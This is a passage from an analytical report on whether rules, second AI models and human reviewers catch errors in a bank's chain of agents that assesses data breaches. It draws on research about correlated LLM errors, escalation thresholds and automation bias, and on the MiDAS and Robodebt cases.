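### A case where rules work well

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a design with fixed rules. Its system reads questionnaires in which organisations describe their AI systems, and looks for gaps in compliance with the AI Act. Rules search each answer for telling phrases and compare numbers with legal minimums. A language model classifies an answer only if no rule applies and the answer is ambiguous. The system reached an F1 of 0.831, compared with 0.533 for GPT-4o given a few examples. It identified every case in which a company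 kept its logs for less than the required six months.

In a small test of 41 answers, the system found 32 of 37 gaps and reported about eight that did not exist. One miss shows how a rule can prevent further checks that would be useful. A company wrote that it tracked the quality of its results, but "offline only". A rule correctly found one gap in this answer, but the system missed a second, the lack of monitoring during operation, because "offline only" was not on the list of phrases. Since one rule had already applied, the system did not use the language model to look for other gaps.

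The task was also easier than an IT-Grundschutz audit. The organisation had already put the relevant facts into short answers to specific questions, and the system accepts those answers as true. Muth and Margraf's agents had to assemble the facts from many documents. A breach assessment starts from logs and files, much like the audit, so the audit's lower scores are probably a better guide to how agents would perform on one.

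### Repeatable and traceable errors

Consistency is a poor measure of quality, though supporters of fixed rules could argue that rules at least make errors repeatable and traceable. Language models do vary. *From Regulation to Implementation* (2026) compared GDPR documents that the same model wrote in different runs. When the prompts gave little context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.51 and 0.57 for consistency, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5 7B scored at least 0.90. Yet Claude's documents were highly complete at every level of context, while Qwen's became more complete only as the prompts included more context.

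Atri argues that legal defence requires repeatable results, and gets them by fixing software versions and random seeds. But one version of Atri's classifier found only a fifth of the relevant contract clauses, and it would miss the same clauses on every rerun.

Traceability helps most after someone finds an error. If the bank discovers that the link between the payment application and the server is missing, it can add the link, recalculate every rating within seconds and list all past incidents that involved the server. If a language model had made each judgement separately, the bank would have to reassess them one by one. A wrong rule affects every similar case, which increases the damage but creates a pattern that an auditor can recognise.

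Traceability does much less to reveal the error. An auditor who follows the record for the server finds nothing wrong, as with the register entry for the sick-leave email. Software can search for suspicious gaps, such as a server in daily use with nothing recorded as depending on it. That search would catch the error in the three-component example, but would miss it if the server had kept a link to an unimportant application and lost only the link to the payments.

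### Terms that a rule cannot settle

Somebody has to interpret the GDPR's exemption for breaches "unlikely to result in a risk" before a programmer can turn it into a rule. *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025) reads the clause as requiring notice only if there actually is an impact, and distinguishes the initial compromise of the data from later harm to people. A programmer who took this to mean actual harm would write a rule that requires no notice on the morning after the sick-leave email, when nobody has been harmed yet. A rule based on the likelihood of harm would require notice, so two rules that each give repeatable results would lead to opposite decisions about the same breach.

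Replacing the term with a number, as the bank did with its severity cut-offs, settles the judgement in advance for every case, including those nobody foresaw. If the company instead lets a language model answer "risk unlikely: yes or no" and passes the answer to the rule as a fact, the model is again making the legal judgement. Nguyen and colleagues found this in a case about marketing emails, where the extracted facts included the statement that the customer's rights did not override the company's interests. That was the legal question the rule was supposed to help answer.

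The rule also needs a default for missing information. The software used by Nguyen and colleagues treats any fact that the model did not extract as not established. In a breach assessment, a system with this default could treat a file as containing no health data because no agent found any. Article 33 has the opposite default, which is to give notice. Kim and colleagues' system records "unknown" as a separate answer. It does not count unknown facts as evidence of a violation, but it can list them for a reviewer.

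A breach assessment could use the same list and require a notice or a human decision whenever an important fact is unknown. This rule would help only when the model records that a fact is missing. In the sick-leave case, the classification agent entered "simple contact data" without reading the second worksheet, so no value was marked unknown and the rule would not have applied.

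## Whether a second model catches the first one's error

Another machine check might have caught the wrong label in the sick-leave case, though a rule for missing facts would not have. A verifier can reread the spreadsheet and assign its own label, or several agents can classify the file separately and vote, but these checks help only if the checkers fail on different files. The chain can also send the case to a person when the agent's confidence is below a threshold (escalation), which helps only if confidence tends to be low when the label is wrong.

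### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two agents each mislabel 10% of files. If their errors are independent, both mislabel the same file in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. In general, the share is

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the error rate and ρ the correlation between the two agents' errors. At ρ = 0.5, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of cases. The second agent then catches 45% of the first one's errors instead of 90%.

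Two agents' errors can be correlated even if the agents never communicate and have nothing in common, because some files are harder than others. If both agents mislabel 5% of the easy files and 55% of the hard ones, and one file in ten is hard, each has an error rate of 10%. But both are wrong in 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² ≈ 3.3% of cases, a correlation of 0.25.

If three independent agents each have a 10% error rate, their majority vote is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases. If the errors of each pair of agents have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is wrong in at least 5.5% of cases. If the agents also tend to fail two at a time, it can be wrong in as many as 14.5% of cases, which is worse than a single agent.

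The bank's chain misses 2.5 of 50 reportable breaches a year and files 199 false reports. Suppose the bank adds a second chain with the same error rates:

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Report only if both chains would | 4.9 missed, 4 false | 3.7 missed, 101 false |
| Report if either chain would | 0.1 missed, 394 false | 1.3 missed, 297 false |
| Let a person decide when they differ | 0.1 missed, 4 false, 395 cases to review | 1.3 missed, 101 false, 197 cases to review |

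The last row assumes that the person always decides correctly. When the chains' errors are correlated, the chains disagree less often, which halves the reviewer's work but raises the number of errors that nobody reviews from about 4 to about 103. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean either that both chains are accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

### Programs written by different people

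Doubts about whether errors are independent are older than language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several programmers write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested 27 versions written independently from one specification, running each on a million inputs. Jack Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, quotes their conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" for this program. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input substantially more often than expected.

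Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and its authors replied that some of the criticism misdescribed their work. An experiment on one program cannot show how strongly errors correlate in general, but this one showed that separate authorship does not guarantee independence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The bank has a similar problem on a smaller scale. With 50 breaches a year, it would need years of data to tell 0.1 shared misses a year from 1.3.

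Cost also limited the method's use, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with them again.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When one model judged another's answers, it tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company.

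For a group of n checkers with average correlation ρ, a common summary is the effective number of independent checkers:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence would predict fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time instead of the expected 99.99%. The majority was right in 72.0% of cases on this dataset, and the best single model in 71.8%. On another dataset, the majority was 6.5 percentage points worse than the best model.

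Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer and deliberately included items on which they disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the disputed items make the test more like a breach assessment, where the facts can support more than one view of how likely harm is.

Stronger models do not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared frontier models, the most capable available, with small open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models chose the better of two answers in 400 cases.

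| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models in the first row come from different companies, yet they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. Voting raised their accuracy by about one percentage point. On 300 cases about safety, voting lowered accuracy from an average of 71% to 68%. The mixed group had the highest effective number, but its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier models, so the effective number alone is a poor guide to which checkers to choose.

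Correlations may be higher still where the answer is a forecast. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while errors among human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. A severity rating is partly a forecast of harm, so a second model's rating based on the same facts may add little.

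### Rereading the evidence

A checker can be much more useful if it also sees the source. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested three small models on judging short factual claims, half of which the researchers had made false, for example by changing a number. The models saw each claim first on its own and then with a trusted reference text.

Without the reference, the majority accepted 42.7% of the claims with a false number. Sending only the disagreements back to the same models with the reference reduced this to 20.1%. The remaining errors were unanimous, so no disagreement triggered the second check. When the models instead checked every claim the majority had accepted against the reference, they accepted no false ones. Without references, the majority of a panel of larger models accepted 44 of 190 false scientific claims. After the panel checked the accepted claims against the published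 abstracts, the majority accepted two.

The equivalent for the bank is to have a verifier reread the source file behind every decision not to notify, about 9,750 a year, including those on which all agents agree. A machine can handle this volume, which would overwhelm a privacy officer.

Zhou and Lin's perfect score depended on someone having already found the right reference. A simple search tool retrieved relevant evidence for only 30% of the false scientific claims. With that tool, the small models still accepted few false claims (1.6%, down from 21.1%), but they also accepted fewer true ones (29.5%, down from 59.5%). A verifier with poor search would reject many correct labels, and a person might have to review each rejection.

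The models also accepted more self-contradictory claims with the reference (13.8%) than without it (1.3%). A verifier that compares a draft notice only with the logs might similarly miss that the notice gives two different dates for the breach. All the claims were short and either true or false, so the experiment is better evidence about checking whether a file contains health data than about checking whether a risk is "unlikely".

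### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for voting. The test was the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong has practically no chance of completing it alone.

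Their system works as follows:

1. Each agent makes a single move. It receives the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position.
2. Software discards answers that are too long or break the required format. It does not try to repair them, because such answers often come from confused reasoning.
3. The system collects answers for the move until one of them is k votes ahead of every other, and then uses that answer for the next move. In the full run, k was 3.

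If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, and the system has a 99.9% chance of solving the whole puzzle. GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, solved it without error.

Voting makes matters worse when the wrong answer is more likely. By the same formula, a vote with k = 3 is right only 7% of the time if p is 0.3. In the sick-leave case, an agent that reads only the first worksheet will choose "simple contact data" almost every time, and asking it again makes the wrong label look better supported.

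The model rarely repeated its errors in the puzzle. When it went through the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. But one move needed 18 rounds of answers, for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues warn that in a long task, a single step with an unusually high error rate can make the whole process fail.

A position in the puzzle contains everything the agent needs to choose the next move, while a label in a breach assessment may omit facts that matter. The strategy also determines one correct move for each position, so the researchers could calculate the right answers in advance and measure p before the expensive million-step run. A legal judgement often has no such answer key, and two qualified practitioners may disagree about it. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a given strategy from working out a strategy. Their million-step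 run tested only execution, and deciding which facts make a breach risky is closer to working out a strategy. They also report promising preliminary experiments in which agents worked out for themselves how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, but those problems also have a single correct answer.

Some compliance steps resemble the puzzle, such as calculating a deadline or comparing the number of affected clients with a DORA threshold, but ordinary software can do those without a vote.

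### Setting a threshold for escalation

In selective classification, a system decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise passes the case on. Atri's contract classifier worked this way but exceeded its 2% error limit on new data. If a threshold only just keeps the error rate within the limit on past cases, chance variation can push it over the limit on new ones.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, calculate that margin. Their method needs a calibration set, a sample of cases that people have already judged:

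1. Start with a very high threshold and count the model's errors among the calibration cases above it.
2. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given that count. With a 10% chance of being wrong, 114 cases without an error give an upper limit of 2%. Two errors in 200 cases give about 2.6%, although the observed rate is only 1%.
3. Lower the threshold step by step for as long as the upper limit stays within the target.

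The method guarantees, with a probability of at least 90%, that the model's automatic decisions will agree with human judgement at the target rate or better. In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, deciding 55.7% of the cases and abstaining on the rest. When GPT-4 Turbo used the observed error rate without a margin, it decided slightly more cases but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

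The better the confidence score, the more cases the system can decide by itself. Jung and colleagues found that models overestimated how often people would agree with them. They got better scores by prompting the model five times, each time with sample judgements from a different annotator, and averaging the results. The models in the study are now old, but the procedure for setting the threshold works with any model.

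Conformal prediction is a related method that produces a set of possible labels. Suppose the bank has 99 labelled files and wants the set to include the correct label 90% of the time. For each file, it calculates 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, and takes the 90th smallest value as the cutoff. For a new file, the set includes every label whose value is at or below the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.75 and the model gives "simple contact data" 70% and "health data" 30%, the values are 0.3 and 0.7. Both labels enter the set, so the file goes to a person. The standard 90% guarantee is an average over all the samples of labelled files the bank could have drawn, so the rate may be lower if its 99 files happen to be unrepresentative.

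Neither guarantee specifically limits missed breaches. Only 0.5% of the bank's events are reportable, so a chain that closed every case without reporting it would satisfy a 1% limit on errors. The bank could apply the same calculation to breaches alone, but to show that the chain misses no more than 2% of them, it would need to test the chain on 114 known breaches without a miss. Collecting that many would take more than two years at 50 a year.

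Both methods also assume that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Jung and colleagues tested a mild change, using answers from models absent from the calibration set, and their method still met its target more than 90% of the time. Zhou and Lin tested larger changes. Their method first checks whether a panel's errors are correlated and, if they are not, lets the panel work without references. One panel passed this check on self-contradictory claims, wrongly accepting about 1% of them. When all the false claims contained altered numbers instead, the same panel accepted 42.9% of them.

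Recalibrating with fresh labelled cases revealed the problem, though not always early. When a tenth of the false claims had changed, a check with 190 new cases detected the problem in nine of ten trials for altered numbers but in only three of ten for altered names. A new HR template at the bank could cause this kind of change. A change in the law would have a greater effect, because some answers in the bank's calibration set would no longer be correct if the Digital Omnibus raised the threshold for notifying the authority.

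### Making a check more independent

Giving the verifier different evidence has the strongest experimental support, because unanimous errors fell so far when Zhou and Lin's models received a reference. A verifier at the bank could open the original attachment and also check a source that the classification agent never used, such as the HR system the file came from.

Another option is to use a different method, such as a short program that searches every worksheet for a list of medical terms. It would find "depression" in "Q3 notes" however confident the classification agent was. It would miss a misspelt diagnosis that a language model would recognise, and might flag the harmless "sickness cover" list, but these mistakes have different causes from the agent's.

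Using another company's model as the second checker does less to avoid shared errors than the change of maker suggests. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models had an average correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 within one company. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07, but the small model's own errors create more disagreements to resolve. At the study's average accuracies, replacing one of two frontier models with a small one would reduce the cases where both are wrong from about 5.5% to 4.8%, but increase disagreements from 11% to 35%. For 10,000 events, the bank would have to resolve about 3,500 disagreements instead of 1,100.

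Rewording the instructions takes less work, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest doing so to stop a model from repeating a mistake. But on Hossain and colleagues' main dataset, errors were as strongly correlated between judges that used different prompt formats as between judges that used the same one.

The verifier should also record its own label before it sees the first agent's, to avoid the false agreement that Reid and colleagues call "conformity bias". Hiding the label does not prevent errors that come from shared instructions. If the bank tells both agents that files from HR contain only contact data, both can mislabel the same spreadsheet even when they review it separately.

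## Whether human reviewers catch errors

When the bank's two agents label a file differently, the privacy officer has to decide which is right. The calculations for that arrangement assumed she always chooses correctly. In practice, people who check automated results accept some errors they would not have made themselves. How many they accept depends on how much time they have, what they see first and how rare the errors are.

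### Automation bias

Automation bias, or over-trust in a system's output, can persist even when other information contradicts the system. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) credits the term to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who divided the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person gives up a correct judgement because the system suggests a wrong one. The privacy officer makes an omission error if she leaves the sick-leave case closed without opening the attachment. She makes a commission error if she recognises the "sickness cover" list as harmless but approves the notice.

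Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can check answers against a known diagnosis. The review *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) pooled studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%.

Errors in a language model's advice can also make the people who consult it less accurate. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received advice without errors, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The average scores were 84.9% and 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since the second group received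 wrong advice on only half of the cases, the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI, so training alone evidently does not prevent the problem.

Experience does more to help reviewers catch errors, but not enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories and showed them suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The table shows how often they chose the correct category.

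| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. A company that tests its reviewers only on cases the agents got right would therefore learn little about which reviewers can catch mistakes.

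The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude toward AI. Many approval screens similarly make it harder to reject a suggestion than to accept it. The privacy officer can accept a label with one click, but to reject it she may have to choose another label, write a reason and send the case back.

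None of these experiments involved breach reports, but lawyers make similar mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The main argument for human approval is that it makes someone accountable. One of the lawyers was accountable for the brief because he had signed it, but he had not read the decisions it cited.

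A reviewer may add little even without automation bias. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help on tasks where people alone outperformed the AI. By that standard, the privacy officer is more useful for judging whether the twelve recipients can be trusted than for rereading 40,000 files.

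### When errors are rare

Reviewers in an experiment may encounter an error in half of their cases, whereas someone at the bank who rereads every case closed without a report would find a missed breach in about one case in 3,900.

People are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They often gave up and answered "no" sooner when tools were rare. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of correct cases has a similar reason to stop looking early, although reading a case file is not the same as searching a picture.

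Human reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when the agents improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications using AI recommendations of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the weaker one. An upgrade that halves the classification agent's errors might therefore reduce the errors in the final reports by less than half.

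*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which covered studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot to think about at once, as a privacy officer does when working to a four-hour deadline at three in the morning.

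### Michigan's fraud findings

Two public benefit systems show what can happen when automated legal conclusions go out with little or no review. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched for benefit fraud. The software compared information from claimants with information from their employers. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer arrived within ten days, it could issue a fraud finding on its own. The claimant then had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount.

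According to a federal appeals court's summary in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the claimants alleged that the agency had sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer checked because they had stopped receiving benefits. A claimant who never saw the questionnaire could therefore be legally found to have lied on purpose.

The agency stopped making fully automated findings in August 2015 and later reviewed those from the previous two years. It announced the results in 2017:

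| How the agency made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An often quoted figure of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 automated findings.

The error rate was about half as high when a person took part, which favors human approval. If the fully automated findings had also been wrong only 44% of the time, false findings would have affected about 16,000 fewer people or claims. But people still let through almost 10,000 false accusations, and a check that leaves 44% of fraud findings wrong is a poor safeguard.

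The comparison can't show how much the staff improved accuracy, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Staff may have handled cases with more evidence, where the findings would have been more accurate anyway. But the figures may also understate how many errors the staff prevented, because the table includes only findings of fraud and omits flagged claims that an employee reviewed and dismissed. And "some human involvement" could mean anything from a thorough investigation to a brief look at the screen.

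### Robodebt's unlawful rule

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, combined a lack of review with an unlawful rule. The government used the scheme to recover suspected welfare overpayments. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed annual income. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

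Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight of unemployment and demand repayment of benefits the person was legally entitled to.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), he said that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

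Robodebt's lack of human review was a separate fault. Before the scheme, staff who found a mismatch between two income records could obtain payslips from the employer, and they usually averaged income only if that failed. Under the scheme, recipients had to find old payslips themselves, and the government applied the average if they did not. An employee with the payslips would have calculated the correct income and found that many of the debts did not exist, whereas one who only checked the division by 26 would have approved them all.

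Several people recognised that the rule was unlawful. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against his decisions nor changed the scheme. Carney could cancel only the debts in the cases he heard, so the software went on producing others by the same rule.

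The bank could have the same problem with its severity cut-offs. A privacy officer who compares each case with the bank's rule will find mislabelled files, but she will approve every case in which the agents correctly applied a bad rule. Somebody with the power to suspend the rule has to check it against the law.

### Companies that skip the check

Teams that skip checks on AI output are nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine, according to Hodge's *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (2026), an article in the trade publication Compliance Week. The figure almost certainly comes from a survey by Enhesa, which sells regulatory information. According to EHS Today's *Skipping AI Review of Compliance Results in Higher Fines* (2026), Enhesa surveyed 273 senior decision makers at multinational companies with at least 5,000 employees. Of the teams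 that skip verification entirely, 37% reported a fine, compared with 13% of the others.

This is a correlation, and the headline in EHS Today overstates it by presenting the fines as a result of skipping review. An understaffed team may skip checks and also miss deadlines unrelated to AI. Companies that operate in more countries have more rules to break and more output to check. A company could also have received its fine before it began to use AI. The bias could also run the other way, because a company that introduces checks after a fine counts among the companies that check, which makes checking look less effective than it is.

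The size of the group that skips verification also matters. If it had 30 teams, 37% would be 11 teams, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 54%. The fines also don't necessarily concern data breaches. Wright (2026), in *Teams that skip AI output verification accuracy suffer for it*, lists sustainability leaders and health and safety staff among the respondents, and they deal with quite different laws. To show that review prevents fines, a researcher would have to assign review at random, or at least follow similar companies from before they introduced it.

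Enhesa's survey is better evidence of how companies work. 40% of teams said that they always or often act on AI-generated regulatory guidance without expert review. Enhesa also found that 76% use AI across the whole compliance function or let it run at least one core task autonomously, but this is weak evidence of autonomy because it combines two answers. In CUBE's *Compliance and risk teams are handling regulatory change faster* (2026), which covers more than 2,000 practitioners, only 10% said that they let AI act autonomously in compliance and risk workflows. CUBE sells compliance software, so it isn't a neutral observer either.

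Companies that do review AI output may not know how well their review works. ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* reports a 2026 survey of 261 ACA clients and members of a professional society for compliance staff. People reviewed AI output continuously at 60% of firms and occasionally at 26%, but only 38% had a formal programme to test the output. Aaron Pinnick of ACA warned that without clear criteria and expertise, review can become "a procedural exercise rather than an effective control".

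### How many cases a person can review

A company larger than the bank might have 400 cases a day for review. At six minutes each, they take 40 hours. If a reviewer can concentrate on cases for six hours a day, the company needs seven reviewers. A single reviewer who tried to finish them all in six hours would have 54 seconds for each, barely enough time to open a spreadsheet and look at both worksheets.

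If the company has only five reviewers, they complete 300 cases a day and leave 100 unread. After two days the queue holds 200 cases, so a new case waits two thirds of a working day before anyone reads it, which is too long for DORA's four-hour deadline. After nine working days, a new case waits three working days. The team can then either miss the GDPR's 72-hour deadline or read faster, and managers will probably notice a missed deadline sooner than a careless approval.

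ITPro's *Finance teams are wasting a quarter of their week checking AI slop* covers a survey of 270 chief financial officers by the software company Datarails. Finance teams in the survey spent 26% of their week checking AI output, or more than ten hours per person in a 40-hour week, even though that output is often a number that someone can compare with a ledger. Companies that count only the hours an agent saves will overestimate how many reviewers they can do without.

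### What makes review effective

Reviewers catch more errors when the evidence is easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can increase people's reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A paragraph on why the sick-leave file is "simple contact data" might therefore make the privacy officer more likely to accept the wrong label. A link that opens the second worksheet would let the officer see the mistake in seconds. The screen should show the file before the agents' summary, and rejecting a label should take no more clicks than accepting it.

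The reviewer could also record her own judgement before she sees the label. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 participants in *To Trust or to Think*. The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the most effective ones the lowest ratings. A company that chooses review software by user satisfaction may therefore choose a less effective design. Judging every case independently also takes longer, so the bank might require it only for notices and for a random sample of closed cases.

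A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting known errors among their cases. Airports do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. Suppose the bank adds 30 cases with known errors to the review queue over a month, and the privacy officer finds 21. Her detection rate is 70%, with a plausible range of 52% to 83%. If she also rejects 14 real errors that month, there were probably about 20 real errors in total (14 / 0.7), and she missed about six.

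The estimate holds only if the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the real ones. Wrong dates and missing names are easy to spot and would make the officer look better than she is, so the set should also include mislabelled attachments and cases wrongly closed as harmless. The software must remove the planted cases before anything reaches an authority. Planting mistakes may also improve her performance directly, since she would see errors more often.

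A reviewer who finds an error needs the authority to act on more than one case. If the privacy officer sees that the classification agent has skipped a worksheet, she should be able to stop every case with a similar file until someone has investigated. She also needs to know that her manager will not hold the delay against her. Hunton's *CIPL Publishes Report on How AI-Powered Tools Can Improve Compliance Outcomes* (2026) describes a report by the law firm's own policy centre, which recommends tools that encourage professionals to challenge AI output. That encouragement will achieve little if the company measures reviewers by the number of cases they close.

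The company can focus its review time where a mistake is hardest to undo. At the bank, that is just before a notice goes out or a case closes without a notice. Review of a draft severity rating can wait, because the bank can still change the rating. Reviewing fewer cases also leaves more time for each. Suppose 8 of the 400 daily cases contain an error, and reviewers who spend six minutes on each case find half of the errors, or four. In the same 40 hours, they could spend 30 minutes on each of 80 cases. If those 80 cases contain six of the errors and the reviewers find 90% of them, they catch 5.4 on average.

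The gain depends on how the company selects the 80 cases. If it chose them at random, the reviewers would have only 1.6 errors to catch on average.

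## Testing a chain of agents before it files anything

Tests before launch can reveal which mistakes change the final outcome, which shows a company where its reviewers' time is best spent. For the bank, the outcome includes both the notices the chain sends and its decisions not to send one.

Testing the five agents separately on clean inputs is not enough, because in the chain they also receive each other's mistakes. In the sick-leave case, the mistake is in the label "simple contact data". A severity agent that turns that label into a score of 1.0 still passes its own test every time. Reid and colleagues warn that combining safe agents does not guarantee a safe system. Tests of single agents are still useful if the inputs contain realistic mistakes. Yu and colleagues used such measurements to predict which conditions would do the most damage to the whole system, but not how much damage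 they would do.

A tester also needs to know what each agent is supposed to do. *FLARE* (2026), a paper on testing groups of agents, notes that developers often describe this in vague text scattered across prompts, code comments and configuration files. If nobody has written down whether the severity agent should question a label, a tester can't tell whether accepting a wrong label is a fault. The bank should therefore start by writing down what the receiving agent at each handoff may assume and what it must check.

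### Analysing each handoff

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three ratings gives a priority number of up to 1,000. One row for the bank's chain might look like this:

| Handoff | Failure | Effect | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
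|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification to severity | Label based on the first worksheet only | Health data scored as contact data; no notice | 9 | 4 | 9 | 324 |

Detection is difficult because "simple contact data" is a permitted value. If the bank added software that counts the worksheets, the detection rating might fall to 3 and the priority to 108. The ratings are judgements, and multiplying them can mislead. A catastrophic failure rated 10, 2 and 2 gets a priority of 40, while a modest one rated 4, 4 and 4 gets 64. The bank should consider severity before priority.

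System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the commands in a system instead of its parts. Nancy Leveson developed it for accidents in which every component works as designed. For each command, the analyst asks what happens if it is missing, comes when it should not, has the wrong timing or order, stops too soon, or lasts too long. By asking these questions about the triage agent's "incident confirmed" message, the analyst can find a problem that a list of faulty parts could miss: if triage withdraws the confirmation after the filing agent has started, the bank can send a false notice even if each agent does its job correctly.

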